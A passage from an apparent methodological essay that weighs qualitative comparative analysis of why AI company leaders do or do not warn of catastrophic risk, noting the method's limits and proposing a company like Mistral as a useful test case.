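Another of their warnings applies to the early-worry column. Having no record of early worry doesn't make Nadella or Huang an early sceptic, just as not being elderly doesn't make someone young. Every row has two companies partly because the table treats missing evidence as a "no".

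QCA also can't measure how much each factor matters. Rubinson and Ragin call it the wrong technique for that, and say it can find combinations of conditions but not explain why they go with an outcome. A conventional statistical model is designed to estimate each factor's separate effect, but eight companies with this much overlap would provide almost no information for doing so.

This test would benefit more from a type of company it now lacks than from a better technique. The most useful addition would be a company that sells its own models, keeps the best ones private and has a leader who never worried about catastrophe. The explanations based on business model and open weights both predict that such a company would warn of catastrophe, while the one based on earlier beliefs predicts that it wouldn't. Mistral would fit this description if it stopped publishing its strongest models, and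 Arthur Mensch's next few interviews would then be worth scoring carefully.
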